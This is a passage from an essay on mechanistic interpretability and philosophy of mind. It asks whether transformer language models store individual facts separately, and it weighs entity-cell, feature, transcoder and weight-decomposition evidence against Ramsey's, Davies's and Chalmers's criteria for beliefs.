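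MLP layers appeared much more stable than attention heads, and most kept a general role throughout. But Hakimi and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one unit, so they compared 32 very large components with 1,024 much smaller attention heads, and they used a stricter threshold for the MLP layers. As they point out, a large unit is likely to look general because it contains so many neurons. An MLP layer could keep its general role while the neurons that store a particular fact changed completely, so the result doesn't show that facts stay in the same place in the MLP layers while the heads that deliver them change.

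## Evidence for compact units: entity cells, feature directions and weight components

Some of the best evidence that part of recall is compact comes from entity cells, neurons that respond to one subject across many prompts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues named them in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Most of the paper's evidence comes from one model.

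### How to find an entity cell

The search uses prompts that mention the same subject but ask about different things, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". (The search for knowledge neurons instead kept the fact fixed and varied the wording.) At the last token of the name, the researchers record each neuron's activation and convert it to z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then compute

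stability score = (average z)² / (standard deviation of z across the prompts)

Three made-up neurons show what the score rewards:

| Neuron | z on first prompt | z on second prompt | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and steady | 11 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 144 |
| Strong but dependent on the question | 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Steady but weak | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

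In each of seven models, Yona and colleagues scored neurons for 200 popular subjects, including people, places and films, and took the highest-scoring neuron for each subject as its candidate cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and roughly half a million neurons, 99% of the candidate cells were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words.

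The score may favour early layers. In these prompts the word "origin" or "role" comes before the name, so attention can mix it into the vector at the name. Deeper layers have had more of this mixing, so a neuron's activation there is likely to vary more with the question, which lowers its score. A later neuron specific to Trump's political career could therefore score badly even if it mattered a great deal for some facts.

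The score also doesn't require a neuron to ignore other subjects, so a neuron that responded to every name could score well. But the 200 subjects in Qwen2.5-7B have 197 different top cells, which rules out that explanation for most of them. The three pairs that share a cell are Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these cells may respond to the word more than to the country, club or person. But Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, the FBI has the same cell whether its name is abbreviated or written out, and Paris has the same cell in several scripts.

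### Suppressing and injecting a cell

Yona and colleagues tested whether a cell matters for recall by multiplying its activation by factors from 1 down to −3. They scored recall relative to the answers the model gives for unfamiliar names. With the Obama cell at −3, the score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump fell only to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression substantially harmed recall for the matching subject without destabilizing the model.

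They describe this as evidence that the cells are necessary, but a negative factor does more than remove a cell. Suppose the vector at "Obama" has a strength of 10 in a direction that identifies him, with 3 coming from the cell and 7 from other neurons. Setting the cell to zero would leave 7, which might be enough. Multiplying it by −3 leaves 7 − 9 = −2, so the cell's reversed output cancels everything the other neurons contributed. The test therefore shows that the direction the cell writes is important for recalling facts about Obama, but not that the model needs the cell.

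In the second test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then activated one cell. They had 262 questions for the 131 cells that had passed the first test, and on 109 of these the unmodified model had the first token of the right answer among its five most probable next tokens. With the right cell active, that token was again in the top five for 63.3% of the 109 questions, compared with 1.8% with the average vector alone and 1.8% with another subject's cell. Allowing more than one cell made little difference. Of 79 subjects, 41 passed with a single cell and 42 when the researchers could use several.

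The wrong-cell control makes this result hard to dismiss. If a subject's identity were spread evenly over thousands of neurons, with no neuron specific to anyone, activating one of them should not recover the name of Obama's wife. But the test makes success easier in two ways. The average vector already represents X as a person or place of some kind, so the cell only has to specify which one. The researchers also tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200, and used the best one for each subject, which they acknowledge could make the results optimistic. At a strength of 200, a neuron's output only has to point more towards Obama than towards anybody else, even if it doesn't represent him cleanly.

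Results in other models are weaker. In the table, a cell passed the injection test if injecting it restored at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and did better than both the uninjected prompt and injecting the wrong cell by a set margin.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, cells that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
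| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Instruction tuning barely changed the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The tuned version had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 subjects, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. But in OLMo, suppressing a cell also harmed recall for the control subject, and in Llama only 5 of 200 subjects had a cell that passed both tests. Either most models identify subjects in a more distributed way than Qwen2.5-7B does, or a search for single neurons misses units that are compact in some other sense.

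### A cell for a subject, not for a fact

Even where entity cells work best, they don't store individual facts. Suppressing the Obama cell impairs recall of facts about him in general, and activating it makes them available again. Yona and colleagues conclude that the cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits". The hand-built Merkel neuron described earlier both recognized the name and added "speaks German". An entity cell seems to recognize the name, while other parts of the network supply most of the facts.

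To change the name of Obama's spouse, they searched for a whole vector to add at the cell's layer, rather than using the cell itself. The vector made the new answer more likely on four wordings of the question while preserving six other facts, including his birthplace, party and vice president. They tried this for only one fact. Such a vector involves the full width of the residual stream, so it doesn't isolate the fact in a small set of neurons.

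The evidence for entity cells is in tension with Google DeepMind's finding that mostly different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. If a single cell gave access to everything about him, it should have mattered for all nine facts. But the two teams studied different models, and Google DeepMind replaced activations with an average, a much milder intervention than multiplying them by −3. A model could also have a shared cell for recognizing Jordan, followed by different neurons for his sport, his team and his draft year.

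### From neurons to features

Superposition is a reason to look for units that are directions instead of neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a direction that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge might stand for bridges or famous landmarks in general, so researchers also have to check that nothing else activates it as strongly.

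To study how the network produces a feature, researchers use a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's *output* from its *input*, again with only a few features active. Its features can then stand in for the layer's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. They trained it to keep both prediction error and feature activity low. Their largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

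They then traced how features affect one another on a given prompt. With attention patterns held at their values for that prompt, the effect of one feature on the input to another is simply

effect = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

An attribution graph is a map of these effects, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

### A factual prompt, step by step

One of their prompts was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completed with "basketball" at 65% probability. The graph has two main routes. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that raise the scores for sports in general, including basketball and football. The name activates basketball features, which raise the score for "basketball" and lower the score for "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either route greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but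 had less effect on the other route. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar division of labour among attention heads.

Ameisen and colleagues made the box labelled "Michael Jordan" in the simplified graph by manually grouping features for "Michael", a layer 1 feature that recognizes the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to both Jordan and unrelated things. One of these mixed features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The full-name feature is a compact unit for a subject, much like an entity cell, but it is only one of several features the model appears to use.

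Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph includes a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. To test the first route, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, which changed the output to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model looked up the state and used the result to look up the capital, so features can separate two steps of recall within a single run. But the swap involved groups of features for the states, and didn't isolate whatever connects Texas with Austin in the weights.

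That connection would be the better candidate for a stored fact. Beckmann proposes a way to look for such connections once researchers have identified the features. For each output feature, he divides the largest incoming weight by the sum of all incoming weights, using absolute values. A ratio near 1 means that one input accounts for nearly all of the incoming weight, which he takes as a sign of recall. However, this test would miss many facts. If 1,000 players each had their own equal weight leading to "plays basketball", the ratio would be only 1/1,000, even though each fact had its own weight.

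### What feature graphs leave out

The graphs describe an imperfect replacement for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with its MLPs fully replaced, its top next word matched the original's on 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts. The average error in reconstructing MLP outputs was about 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they add the missing part back as "error nodes", which make the final output exact but have no interpretation. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they can show what moved from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt but not why the model attended to that word. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

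The method can also make recall look more compact than it is. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When each layer had its own transcoder, the graph contained a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. When each transcoder could write to many layers, the chain was reduced to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" over many layers, one feature in the graph represents a process spread through the network.

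The number of features also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on a small model with dictionaries of 4,000 and 32,000 features. The number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, because the larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones. A large enough transcoder could assign a separate feature to every training example. Finding a feature for one fact in a dictionary of 30 million would therefore be weak evidence that the model itself keeps that fact separate.

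The strongest weights between features also don't provide a list of facts. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Favoring pairs that are often active together produced a more sensible list, but that list depended heavily on the text used to measure how often they were active together.

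### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to divide the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting them into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few as possible for any one input. Their method worked on toy models but took a lot of computation, because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, which each read one direction and write another. A matrix can have more of these components than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate items in superposition.

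A matrix can be written as a sum in countless ways, and a sum that fits perfectly may still reveal nothing about how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe such a case. For every input in the training data, one invents a component that produces the right output for that input on its own, then adds a leftover component so that all the components sum to the original matrix. The theorem by Garcia and colleagues, which writes any suitable layer as a sum with one term per input, raises a similar worry.

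Their solution is a stricter requirement that any combination of the components an input doesn't need can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Made-up components fail this test because leaving a few of the unneeded ones switched on would change the output. The requirement also means that components that cancel each other count as needed. If one adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

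There are too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate, for each token, how important each component is on a scale from 0 to 1. They then weaken each component by some amount, but never below its estimated importance. Some of these amounts are random, and an adversary chooses the others by searching for the most damaging combination. Training adjusts the components and the importance estimates so that this weakening changes the original network's output as little as possible.

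### Components in a small language model

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 components had an appreciable effect, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Unlike the transcoders, the method didn't use more components when more were available. Across a set of runs in which the maximum number varied eightfold, each run used between 6,500 and 7,000. This is some evidence that the components reflect divisions in the network and not just the size of the dictionary.

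The description is still far from complete. When the model ran with only the components estimated to have any importance, it performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. An adversary using only the supposedly unneeded components could do moderate damage with 20 search steps and wreck the output with 320.

The example closest to a fact is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. One route to this answer starts at "princess", where components in the first MLP layer add information about being female. Attention in the last layer then carries that information to "lost". Removing one component that writes the result of this attention step changed the model's top prediction to "his". But one of the MLP components on this route also responds to many women's names and to unrelated text, much of it scientific,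 so it serves many associations besides the one between princesses and "her".

The same example shows how a short explanation can mislead. Six components gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. When Bushnaq and colleagues required the explanation to withstand the adversary, it grew to 150 components, and even then the worst combination lowered the probability to 0.443.

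A component can be compact and still spread across several attention heads. None of the components that determine where the second attention layer attends was confined to a single head. One pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the pair greatly weakened this behaviour across those heads. An experiment on individual heads would have made the mechanism look distributed, though a single pair of components accounts for much of it.

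The researchers also edited one component by hand. It was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and changing the direction it writes made the model predict ":o" instead. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between making this change and preserving other predictions, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case. The edit shows that a component can be used to change a behaviour, but this behaviour was a general habit, not a fact.

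### Larger models and the search for single facts

The method has not carried over well to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tested it on one weight matrix from each of three models. To check whether a component had a recognizable meaning, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five passages, four in which the component was active and one from another component. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

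| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Their own method pairs each component with a feature of the residual stream and uses the component only when that feature is active. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. However, it drops the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination. That requirement ruled out made-up components in the earlier work, so the new components may be easier to read partly because they describe the network less faithfully.

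Cao and colleagues tested whether their components have specific effects. They chose a feature, removed from the weights the components that most influenced it, and compared its change with the changes in other features. In Qwen-3-8B, these edits were 6.7 times as specific as removing random components. But they were still far from specific, because the chosen feature's change was only about 5% of the change in the others.

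They split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, but split only one matrix in each of the two larger models. One component in GPT-2's layer 7 is active in text about NBC, ABC and Fox. It connects to a second component, which is active in news-related text generally and writes features for news and newspapers. This resembles a stored association between broadcasters and news, but several broadcasters share it, and no part of it corresponds to a separate fact about NBC.

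None of the components described in these studies matches a single fact. This is weaker evidence against single-fact components than it may seem, because the researchers mostly looked at grammar, punctuation, names and topics, in models too small to know many facts. Bushnaq and colleagues also counted a component as in use only if its average importance was above one millionth. A component that mattered only for Merkel's mother tongue would not be counted unless that fact came up at least about once per million tokens.

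*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes how the technique behind Goodfire's work on memorized text uses this rarity. The technique collects the activations that enter a weight matrix and the gradients on its output side, and finds the main directions of variation in each. Pairing one direction from each set gives a rank-one component. The components most involved in reciting memorized passages are those along which a small change to the weights has the least effect on the model's average loss over the data. But the directions within each set are perpendicular, while the keys of different facts often overlap, so the components can't in general match facts one to one.

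A fairer test would use a network whose stored facts are known, such as the layers that Garcia and colleagues built with one term per fact. If a decomposition method could recover those terms from the finished weights, its failure to find single-fact components in a trained language model would be much stronger evidence against such components.

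## Ramsey's tests applied to the transformer evidence

Researchers have not found a part of a transformer that stores exactly one fact, but none of the three tests requires one. A fact could be stored in thousands of shared weights and still pass them all. Before applying the tests, we need to check whether the 1990 argument covers transformers, because Ramsey and colleagues limited it to networks that meet three conditions.

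### Do transformers meet the conditions of the 1990 argument?

Ramsey and colleagues require that the network store information in a widely distributed way, and they use this phrase in two senses. In the weaker sense, each fact uses many weights and each weight serves many facts. Transformers fit this description well, because most of the facts tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need several layers, and large models store facts too efficiently to give each one its own neurons. In the stronger sense, it is "not possible to isolate the representation of particular propositions" in the network. Such a network would fail the separability test almost by definition, so we can't assume that transformers are distributed in this sense.

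The condition that hidden units have no obvious meaning holds for some neurons but not others. The neuron in Pythia 2.8B that helps pick out baseball players also responds to the heading "External Links". But in Qwen2.5-7B, many popular subjects seem to have their own neuron. The condition is also about individual units, while the best candidates for meaningful parts of a transformer are directions that run across many units. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that if one unit stands for dogs and another for fur, a strong connection between them could be a stored proposition. It is hard to see why a connection between two directions should be different. A transformer could therefore meet this condition as worded and still contain the kind of connection it was meant to exclude.

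The remaining condition is that researchers offer the network as a theory of memory. Engineers build language models to be useful, and few people think Llama is a theory of how human memory works. So findings about Llama can show at most whether Llama itself has separate memories, not that people have no beliefs.

Even for Llama, someone could say that the facts exist at a higher level of description and that the weights merely implement them. Ramsey and colleagues had in mind theories that compete at the same level, so that only one can be right. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that a system can have several good explanations at once. A description of a model's algorithm may predict its output better, but a description in terms of beliefs may be easier to understand and capture generalizations the first misses. If Chalmers is right,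 a complete account of the weights would not by itself show that a model has no beliefs. One would also have to show that no description in terms of beliefs fits what the weights do, and the three tests are a way to check that.

### Losing one fact and keeping the rest

A fact can be spread over many parts and still be separable, as the example of the word processor with scattered files shows. A duplicated fact can be separable too. Someone can delete a letter saved in three folders, though they have to find all three copies. Recall usually takes several layers, and Hochman and colleagues could force about 80% of facts through a second set of layers, but neither finding counts against separability. Redundancy does change what we should conclude from a failed deletion, because if Llama still answers "German" after someone removes part of the model, they may have removed only one of two copies.

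Sharing is a more serious threat, because removing a shared part can damage other facts. But several of the clearest findings of sharing concern parts that are more like background knowledge than like facts:

- In BERT, two facts with the same relation shared more than a quarter of their knowledge neurons, while facts with different relations shared almost none.
- In Pythia 2.8B, relation heads raise the names of many countries when a prompt asks for a country, whatever the subject.
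- In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the Obama cell harms recall of facts about Obama in general.

Ramsey and colleagues let Henry keep his background knowledge of cars and refrigerators when he forgets where the keys are. Similarly, a model may need one mechanism to recognize Obama and another to recognize that the answer should be a country. Destroying either mechanism would remove many facts, which would show that those facts depend on a shared mechanism but not that they depend on one another.

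The measurements of overlap between keys are more relevant. Hu and colleagues found some overlap in every layer they examined, which means that changing one fact in such a layer slightly changes the output for others. Suppose the typical overlap is 0.01. An edit then shifts the output for an unrelated fact by 1% of the intended change, which will rarely matter. If later edits push in unrelated directions, their effects add up like random steps, in proportion to the square root of the number of edits:

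total shift ≈ 0.01 × √(number of edits)

The shift is about 10% of a full change after 100 edits and about 100% after 10,000. A model could therefore lose any *one* fact without disturbing the others, even if it could not lose thousands that way. The separability test requires only the loss of one fact, since Henry forgets only one thing during his nap.

Real edits do more damage than this. ROME can make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits, so either some overlaps are much larger than 0.01 or the edits cause other harm. Part of the damage comes from the editing method, since MEMIT, which computes a whole batch of edits together, inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J and lowered the neighbourhood score by only about ten percentage points.

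The hardest case is a pair of facts about the same subject. Merkel's mother tongue and the office she held have nearly the same key in ROME, so the calculation above doesn't show that one can be changed without the other. Some evidence suggests that such facts can be separated. In Pythia, different facts about Michael Jordan depended on mostly different neurons, and Yona and colleagues found a vector that changed the name of Obama's spouse while preserving six other facts about him. But this evidence covers only one athlete in one model and one edit in another, and CounterFact doesn't test whether facts about the same subject can be separated.

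A proper test would also have to distinguish damage from the legitimate consequences of changing a belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested separately whether changing one belief correctly changes the beliefs it entails and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones. For the second test, it used pairs of statements that are logically neutral towards each other. Both tests matter for Merkel. If an edited model can't complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" but still writes that she grew up speaking German, the edit has blocked one sentence without removing the belief. If the model also can't name her party any more, the edit has removed too much.

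Most edits insert a new answer without removing the old one, which the new answer may simply outweigh. Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence of real loss, because retraining recovered far fewer of the old facts after their edits to the lookup layers than after edits chosen by tracing. But they changed many athletes' sports at once, so they did not remove one fact alone.

Transformers therefore come close to passing when the facts are about different subjects, if overriding a fact counts as losing it. Nobody has shown whether they pass when the facts are about the same subject.

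### Which fact did the model use?

When a model answers "German" to the Merkel prompt, it might use the fact that her mother tongue is German, or the facts that she is German and that most Germans speak German. These possibilities are especially hard to tell apart because English uses the same word for the language and the nationality.

A model might not store them as two facts. Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads raise the scores of many of a subject's attributes regardless of the question, while other mechanisms raise the scores of answers of the right type. Suppose one part of the network connects Merkel with "German" in some general way, and another raises the scores of all language names. The sum would favour "German" even if nothing in the weights connected Merkel with *speaking* it. It would then make no sense to ask which of the two facts the model used, just as Ramsey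 and colleagues said of their network.

Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by adapting the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas features for California features and changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". For Merkel, this would mean replacing the features for German nationality with those for French nationality. If the answer became "French", the model was relying on nationality. If it stayed "German", and no backup mechanism had compensated, the model had another source. If researchers could find no way to change the nationality without also changing the language, that would suggest a single undivided association. Belgian subjects would be a useful check because "Belgian" is not a language, so the model couldn't answer by copying the nationality.

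Now suppose that both facts are present and add to the score for "German", and that the next-best answer scores 1.5. These invented numbers show four ways the model could arrive at the same word.

| Case | From the language fact | From nationality | Language fact removed | Nationality removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the language fact is in use | 3 | 0 | 0, wrong answer | 3, "German" |
| Either is enough | 2 | 2 | 2, "German" | 2, "German" |
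| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1, wrong answer | 1, wrong answer |
| Nationality is a backup | 3 | 0, but 3 if the language fact is missing | 3, "German" | 3, "German" |

Every row has a definite answer, so additive routes don't prevent a transformer from passing the causal-role test. We already accept that Clouseau may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. With a transformer, we could also say how much each belief contributed. Niwa and colleagues came close to doing this when they measured two routes for facts that depend on the year and found that the routes' contributions roughly added up.

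Backups are no obstacle either, and Ramsey and colleagues describe one themselves. Alice's wish to send e-mail may play no part in her trip to the office, but they say it might have become active and taken her there if she hadn't wanted to see her research assistant. Backups do make removal a poor way to find out what happened. In the table, removing a fact gives the same results for "either is enough" and "nationality is a backup", so the two differ only in the intact run. But researchers can examine a transformer's intact run. McGrath and colleagues could tell that attention layer 20 was compensating for the loss of layer 18 because they knew how much layer 20 had contributed before.

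A harder problem is that contributions are rarely exactly zero. If keys overlap a little, an unrelated fact about Angela Davis may add a thousandth of a point to the score for "German". Ramsey and colleagues require some beliefs to be causally inert on a given occasion, but almost nothing in such a layer is strictly inert. Still, no one would say that Clouseau had reasoned from his belief about the train because it had a tiny effect on his conclusion. A sensible version of the test has to ignore very small contributions, and the cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary.

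Asking the model how it reached its answer won't settle the matter, because, as Chalmers notes, the reasoning a model writes out is often an inaccurate account of its internal process. He suggests that researchers aim for "reason logging", a record of which of a system's attitudes led to which others. A working reason log would give researchers a general method for applying the causal-role test. So far they have only isolated results like the one about Dallas. Nobody has shown that a determinate answer exists for two facts as close as Merkel's language and her nationality.

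### What models that store the same fact have in common

Ramsey and colleagues compared individual weights, so networks A and B looked "chaotically" different to them. That comparison can't work for transformers, because swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the layer computes. A layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1 such arrangements, and no one would say that they store different facts. Any feature that two models share must be one that stays the same when the neurons are reordered.

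Model families differ in much more than the order of their neurons. Many popular subjects seem to have an entity cell in Qwen2.5-7B, but very few do in Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. The best layers for editing also vary from model to model. These arrangements can also change within a single model. In OLMo-7B, the attention heads that served only one answer changed repeatedly during training, long after the model had learned most of the facts. If we want to say that OLMo stored the same fact throughout, we can't identify the fact with those heads.

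Most of the models tested roughly follow the three-stage account of recall. But the account covers how they recall facts in general, so this similarity doesn't distinguish the models that can recall Merkel's mother tongue from those that can't.

A more promising candidate for the common feature is a causal pattern. Models that store the fact might all have some internal state that arises from different ways of mentioning Merkel and leads to "German" in answer to differently worded questions about her language. Having such a state is more than giving the right answers, because a huge table of memorized sentences could give the same answers without one. The description could also apply equally well to Qwen and Llama, whether the state involves one neuron or thousands. Ramsey and colleagues asked for a common feature described in terms of weights and units, and this one might not qualify. But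 Ramsey later softened his position on this point, and Egan's example of the gene for sickle-cell anaemia suggests that the demand was too strict.

### Davies's common causes and Budding's case for tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a condition of this kind in 1990, the same year as Ramsey and colleagues' paper. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that some language models meet it.

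Davies wanted a notion of knowledge that requires less than explicit statements, such as a database contains, but more than behaviour that fits a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might fit the rule "pointed ears mean cat" and the rule "slit pupils mean cat" equally well, and we may not be able to tell from its answers alone which rule guides it. For Davies, a system has *tacit knowledge* of a rule only if something inside it corresponds to the rule and helps cause its behaviour, even if nobody could identify the rule by inspecting the system.

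His main condition is *causal systematicity*. Take a group of inputs and outputs whose meanings share a pattern, such as all the prompts whose answer depends on the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. A system is causally systematic with respect to that pattern if a single mechanism, a "causal common factor", is responsible for all of those answers. A system that has memorized each prompt separately is not causally systematic. The two kinds of system may give identical answers until someone intervenes. Suppose we change whatever leads from the first prompt below to "Paris", so that it leads to "Rome".

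| Prompt | Answer before | After, with a common factor | After, with separate memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

Davies also requires that the inputs and outputs have meanings, which is easy to grant for text, and that inputs with the same meaning share some property that sends them to the same mechanism. He thought networks with distributed representations fail the second requirement. The pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so nothing guarantees that both patterns reach the same mechanism.

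Budding replies that we don't need an identical property. Transformers turn words into vectors, words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and similar vectors tend to receive similar processing. For prompts that use the same name, she may be conceding more than she has to. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a token's first vector is generic and that context changes it only as it passes through the layers. Every prompt that contains "Eiffel Tower" therefore starts with the same vectors for that name, apart from any information about word position. Her weaker requirement of similarity is more useful when prompts use different names for the same thing. Later work on entity cells supports her here, since the FBI's cell in Qwen2.5-7B responds to both the abbreviation and the full name.

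Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from Meng and colleagues' work with tracing and ROME. She uses tracing only for the location, and bases her claim that the MLP layers contain common factors on ROME's edits, which carried over to reworded prompts and mostly did not affect other subjects (middle column of the table). So the finding that tracing barely predicts where an edit will work, which she discusses, does not refute her argument. She also acknowledges that superposition may blur the boundaries between common factors and that a common factor may span several layers.

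However, the edits don't show that the model's *original* answer about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris", depended on something stored in the edited layer. ROME worked almost equally well at layers 1, 13 and 25 of GPT-J, and its formula would work even on a matrix that stored nothing. An edit that carries over to new wordings does show that those wordings all pass through some common state at the edited layer. A system that memorized each prompt separately wouldn't behave this way. But the common state may only identify the Eiffel Tower.

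A system can be causally systematic with respect to one pattern and not another, so it also matters whether a common factor is for a subject or for a single fact. An entity cell for Obama is a common factor for questions about Obama, but tacit knowledge of whom he married would require a common factor for that fact. Budding requires that a common factor play no part in answers of any other type, which makes her condition about as strict as the separability test. The specificity scores she relies on come from prompts about *other* subjects, so they are better evidence of common factors for subjects than for facts. Guo and colleagues' edits are better evidence for her purposes because they seem to have reached the source of the old answers, but Guo and colleagues also edited facts in groups.

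If someone really erased the Merkel fact as one set of prompts uses it, and the model still produced it in response to other wordings, that would count against a common factor and therefore against tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Benz and colleagues' finding that the tracing peak moves with the wording only hints that there is no common factor, because the same stored item could have its largest effect at different layers in different sentences.

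### Chalmers on reading beliefs from a network

Chalmers asks what it would take to read a system's beliefs and goals from its internal workings, a project he calls *propositional interpretability*. To attribute a belief, researchers need to know how concepts combine into a proposition and whether the model treats that proposition as true, as a goal or as a supposition. Finding features for single concepts isn't enough, because features for Merkel and for German could both be active whether the model represents that she speaks German, that she is German, or that she once met a German.

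He counts causal tracing as a form of propositional interpretability, because it looks for the representation of a whole fact, but he lists three limitations. The representations it finds don't seem robust. After a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", and models seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Tracing can only look for one fact the researcher has chosen in advance, so it can't produce an open-ended list of what a model believes. It applies to beliefs but not, so far, to goals or degrees of confidence.

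Tracing also has a problem with how it assigns content. Chalmers observes that it relies almost entirely on a state's effects, here whether restoring the state brings back "Paris". But restoring all the subject's vectors at the very bottom of the network also brings back "Paris", and those vectors contain little more than the name. If having the right effect were enough, the bare name would count as representing where the tower is.

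Millière and Buckner describe a stricter standard. A state must carry information about what it represents, which researchers can check with a probe, and the system must use that information. The state must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a model gives the wrong mother tongue for someone. If the error comes from a false representation, researchers should be able to detect the wrong language in the model's activations with a probe, and changing those activations to encode the right language should correct the answer. This would be a much better reason to speak of a belief than a tracing peak. It would still be evidence only of a belief active during one run, which Chalmers calls occurrent. He expects a network's dispositional beliefs to be in its weights.

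Chalmers would not be much troubled if transformers failed Ramsey's tests. On his account, even a thermostat has some "generalized" propositional attitudes, since it represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. He grants that folk psychology's categories may need replacing, but thinks something like beliefs and goals will survive. It would trouble him more if attributing beliefs to a model turned out to be useless for prediction, for instance because its answers about Merkel's language changed with every rewording or translation.

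Some evidence points that way for current methods. Millière and Buckner report an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained to recognize true statements did worse than chance on their negations, so the probes had evidently learned to detect something other than truth. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, conclude that matching internal features or circuits with categories such as belief is too fragile to give the results researchers want. This is a strong objection to current tools, but a weaker one to Chalmers's project, which he expects to take decades, because the failure of one probe doesn't show that a better one would find nothing.

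### Beckmann on beliefs in the weights

More specifically, Beckmann suggests treating an association between two directions in a model as a dispositional belief. If one direction stands for Michael Jordan and another for playing basketball, the weights that connect them are there whether or not anyone has mentioned Jordan. Beckmann leaves the details for later work.

This directly answers the claim that a network's dispositions are inseparable because the same weights produce them all. Even if an association used every weight, one could subtract it without changing the other associations, as in the four-weight layer, at least if the directions were perpendicular.

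But as Beckmann himself points out, the mathematics doesn't determine whether a matrix is recalling anything. Suppose a layer has input features for Michael and Jordan and an output feature for basketball. We can describe the weights as storing what to add when each input is active, which sounds like recall, or as a pattern that the layer compares its inputs with, which sounds like recognition. Both descriptions give the same output for every input.

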